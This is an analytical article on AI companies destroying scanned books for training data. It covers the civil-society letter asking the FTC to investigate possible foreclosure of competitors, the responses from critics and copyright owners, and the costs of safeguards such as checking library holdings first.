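A chatbot trained on a book doesn't replace access to the scan. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models could recite their training books almost word for word, and one exhibit contains the remark that they "memorize A LOT, like A LOT". But in Claude, separate software filtered users' requests and the model's answers so that no infringing text reached users. Alsup left authors free to sue if that changed, so Anthropic has good reason to stop anyone from using Claude to read a whole copyrighted book.

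Users can still get summaries and answers that draw on the book, but these are least reliable for the books preservationists worry about most. Models memorise text best when it appears many times in their training data. A famous novel turns up in many copies and quotations, while the history of an anglers' club may appear only once, or not at all if the engineers left it out. A chatbot asked about the club may mix facts from the book with plausible inventions, and a reader without the book can't tell them apart.

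### The letter to the Federal Trade Commission

On 21 August 2026, more than a dozen civil society groups, led by Demand Progress Education Fund, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, to investigate AI companies' destruction of books. They asked it to find out how many books the companies are destroying and how often these are among the last copies, and to decide whether the practice unfairly shuts out competitors. They did not ask it to restrict AI training. Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026) also names the Consumer Federation of America and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance as signatories.

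The groups argue that text written before generative AI is valuable for training, and that nobody can produce more of it. Some of it exists only on paper, in foreign, small-press and out-of-print books. If a company buys such a book, scans it and destroys it, a rival that arrives later may find no copy to buy. Competition lawyers call this input foreclosure, which means keeping rivals from something they need to make their product. The groups add that rivals who do find the text may have to pay more for it.

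They present the book-buying as the latest example of a wider pattern. They write that large technology companies have hired away the founders and core engineers of promising start-ups, secured special access to scarce computing power, and signed contracts with publishers and forums for data that others can't use.

The groups answer the obvious defence that Judge Alsup has already approved the scanning by pointing out that nobody had asked him about competition. They cite *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that a patent did not automatically protect a drug company's deal with its rivals from competition law. They also quote a 1937 appeals court decision that a copyright is "not a license to engage in unfair competition".

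This part of the argument is sound. Stout (2026) argues similarly in *Generative AI*, a George Mason Law Review article, that fair use excuses copyright infringement but doesn't settle whether the same conduct breaks other laws. Stout cites the FTC's October 2023 comment to the Copyright Office, in which the agency said that misusing copyrighted material could be an unfair practice in some circumstances. But the groups still have to show that the book-buying harms competition.

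### Whether rivals could be shut out

The number of last surviving copies that have been lost is unknown, so the central factual claim in the groups' argument is still a guess. They call this unknown number "the crux of our request" because they want the FTC to use its power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to make companies answer questions. That is a reasonable use of the power, which doesn't require the FTC to accuse anyone first.

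Large-scale foreclosure is unlikely, given what is known about surviving copies. If a specialised monograph disappears from the market but 40 libraries have it, a rival can ask one of them to lend it for scanning, as Google did. That would be slower and would need a willing library, so the purchases are more likely to raise rivals' costs than to keep them from getting the text at all.

A developer also needs a great many books rather than particular ones. Alsup accepted that training one model takes hundreds of thousands of books when they are mixed with other text, or millions if the developer uses nothing else. Libraries in the United States and Canada have about 100 million catalogue records for printed books. The highest estimate of the bulk orders is three million books worldwide, about 3% of that number. Even if every one had been the last copy of its title, a rival developer would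 still have had plenty of books to choose from.

Exclusive texts would also give their owner little advantage. If a company held the only text of 10,000 books of 100,000 words each, it would have a billion words, or 0.1% of a trillion-word training set. Its model might answer better on the few subjects those books cover, but customers would be unlikely to choose a chatbot for that reason. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have done without books by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing. Books were cheaper, which again supports the argument about costs more than the one about exclusion.

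The groups' theory also depends less on destruction than their phrase "hoard-and-destroy" suggests. If a company bought the only copy for sale and kept it on a shelf forever, rivals would be no better off than if the company had destroyed it. Destruction matters to competition only if the company would otherwise have sold the book or given it to a library.

*AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026), a reply from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, summarises the case Jack Nicastro made in *Reason* magazine against the letter. Nicastro argues that publishers can print more copies, that out-of-print books are often still abundant and that other training data is plentiful. Reprinting is a better answer than it may seem, because a 2027 reprint of a 1985 book contains the same human-written text. But it requires a surviving publisher and a copy to print from, and the groups had already limited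 their claim to cases where reprinting is impractical or impossible.

ITIF adds that no evidence shows AI companies have used their power as dominant buyers (monopsony power) to bid up book prices. But nobody has measured prices across the market, so the lack of evidence is weak support for either side. Nicastro concludes that the FTC shouldn't waste resources on an investigation. His conclusion goes too far if the first step is a list of questions, because the answers would also settle whether he is right about abundance.

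Anthropic's statement to the press doesn't address competition. Tom's Guide's *Millions of books are reportedly being slaughtered to train AI* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that sourcing books is "a widely used approach" across the industry. If many developers are buying books, no single company is likely to corner the supply. But more buyers also means more copies destroyed, which makes the loss of a scarce title more likely.

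The groups' other concern, largely separate from market share, is that a company holding the only surviving text of a book could delete, alter or withhold it, and nobody could produce the original to challenge the company. They end their letter, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), by warning of companies becoming "the sole holders of humanity's written works". Libraries hold copies of most books, so the warning is wrong for those, but it would be right for a true last copy, and would matter just as much if the text had no commercial value.

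### What the commission has done

IANS's *FTC urged to probe AI firms destroying books* (2026) reported on the day of the letter that the FTC had not announced whether it would investigate. The agency appears not to have answered publicly by early December. The OECD's machine-written entry, *AI Companies Accused of Destroying Books for Model Training, Prompting FTC Scrutiny*, has a misleading title, because its text describes only the groups' request.

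The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over consumer and safety risks from their products, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026), which reposts a CNBC report. Requests for documents and executives' testimony are to follow. The report doesn't mention books, but the inquiry is easy to mistake for a reply to the letter because it became public less than six weeks later and involves one of the same companies.

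The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has shown little sympathy for large content companies that try to claim a share whenever others train models on their data. He said these attempts feel like "rent-seeking", meaning collecting money without producing anything, according to MLex's *US FTC chair warns about 'rent-seeking' by large content companies*. That remark doesn't show what he thinks of the letter, which asks for no payments to copyright owners.

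### Objections from copyright owners and politicians

The Copyright Alliance, which represents US copyright owners, wants the scanning itself ruled unlawful. Its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, argues in *AI Developers' Trail of Book Destruction* (6 August) that a buyer's right to throw away a book does not include the right to copy it first, and that no "destroy the original copy" loophole exists. He considers Alsup's ruling an outlier that other AI companies have taken as permission.

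The first point is correct, but Alsup agreed with it, so Anthropic needed a fair use defence for the scans. Kupferschmid's precedents are more of a threat. In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi*, an appeals court rejected a fair use defence from a company that resold customers' digital music files and removed the sellers' copies. In the Internet Archive case, the judges rejected one for scans of purchased books. But both organisations passed copies to other people, which Anthropic did not do with its scans. Alsup used the same distinction to explain why the *Napster* file-sharing case didn't apply. An appeals court could still decide that replacing paper with a file is not enough, but these precedents don't require that result.

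Kupferschmid overstates the scale of the purchases, writing that developers are buying "billions of books". Anthropic's documented purchases and the highest estimate of the 2026 orders are both in the millions.

A copyright win that forced AI companies to pay for licences would also do less for old books than the rhetoric implies. Companies could get recent titles as files from publishers, so they would not need to buy and cut up printed copies. But many publishers of older books have closed, so there would often be nobody to license the text. A developer might then leave the book alone, or might buy it anyway and trust that no copyright owner would sue.

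In Europe, a proposal to stop the practice has attracted very little support. Geonov (2026) posted *Stop Destroying Books for AI data* on the European Citizens' Initiative forum, a website where people discuss ideas for EU laws, to ask for help with a new initiative. When the page was last saved, the post had 1,263 views, three votes and one comment. The proposal is not a registered initiative. To register one, organisers from seven EU countries must submit a formal proposal to the European Commission, and they then need a million signatures within a year. The Commission must respond to a successful initiative but does not have to propose a law.

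Geonov claims that the buying breaks European law and leaves no paper trail. The post doesn't name the law, and dealers' order histories are a paper trail, though one that often ends at an intermediary. Geonov also claims that buyers targeted European shops throughout 2025, but the earliest European orders that dealers have dated are from spring 2026.

Politicians have made and heard equally broad claims. US Senator Chris Murphy accused companies like Anthropic of wanting to "destroy as much purely human-created work as they can", as quoted in Dunavin's *Murphy says AI companies are destroying rare books* (2026). Anthropic's internal papers point to a different motive, cheap scanning. In November, the Irish Writers Union told a parliamentary committee that technology firms had bought about two million used books to scan and destroy, according to Entangled Text's *Irish Writers Union tells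 lawmakers AI firms bought 2 million used books* (2026). The number matches the upper figure in Anthropic's proposal to scanning companies, so the union may have been repeating one company's plan as the industry's total.

### Possible remedies

No law requires AI companies to check whether a book is scarce before cutting it up. Critics and librarians have suggested several kinds of safeguard, which differ greatly in cost and legal risk. The table gives rough costs for two million books of 300 pages each. The labour and storage figures depend on assumptions explained below.

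| Remedy | Likely extra cost | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Scan every book without cutting it | $6 million to $60 million | Keeping the paper weakens the argument that one copy replaced another |
| Check library holdings before cutting | About $100,000 in labour | None |
| Publish a list of scanned titles | Very little | Supplier contracts and the risk of lawsuits |
| Deposit the files with a library | A few thousand dollars a month for storage | Sharing files outside the company |

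Scanning every book without cutting it is the most obvious remedy and the most expensive, at an assumed extra one to ten cents a page. This would also spare common books that nobody needs to save, and would leave the company with both the paper and the scan, which Alsup's reasoning doesn't cover. Borrowing from a library would avoid the problem of what to do with the paper. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic considered approaching libraries such as the New York Public Library, but not whether it wanted to borrow their books or buy them.

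Checking library holdings first would protect many more scarce books per dollar. Workers at Amazon's Las Vegas site already scan each barcode to look for duplicates, and software could search union catalogues at the same time. If it flagged 2% of the two million books as scarce, a person could check those 40,000 in about 3,300 hours at five minutes each, which would cost $100,000 at $30 an hour. The company could then resell the scarce books without scanning them, which US law clearly allows. If it wanted their text, it could photograph them for an extra $1.2 million, at ten cents a page, and accept the legal risk for those books alone.

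Because union catalogues have gaps, a company should treat a book with no catalogue record as scarce until someone has checked. This would protect some of the local pamphlets that libraries overlooked, but also many ordinary books.

Anthropic could publish a list with little work because it already has a catalogue of its scanned books. Titles and ISBNs are facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Anthropic's reluctance is easier to explain by the lawsuits a list could invite and by what competitors might learn from it. During *Bartz* the company handed over a spreadsheet showing what went into its training data, then took it back, and the two sides were still disputing it when Alsup ruled. A list published after the books were cut up for scanning couldn't save them, but libraries could use it to learn which of their own copies had become more important. The FTC could collect the titles confidentially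 and have librarians check them, which would answer the groups' main question without giving competitors the list.

Depositing the files is the only one of these remedies that would help if the last paper copy had already gone. At an assumed 100 megabytes a book, two million files would take up 200 terabytes, which is cheap to store. Depositing them is harder legally, because Alsup's ruling relied on the files staying inside Anthropic. HathiTrust's court victory offers some support for a library that holds scans for search, but its members had owned the books, so a library that received a file of a book it never had would be in a weaker position.

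Legislators could remove that obstacle by letting a national library hold such files but keep them closed to readers, opening one early only if nobody could find a paper copy. Otherwise, readers would have to wait until 2081 for the file of the 1985 book.
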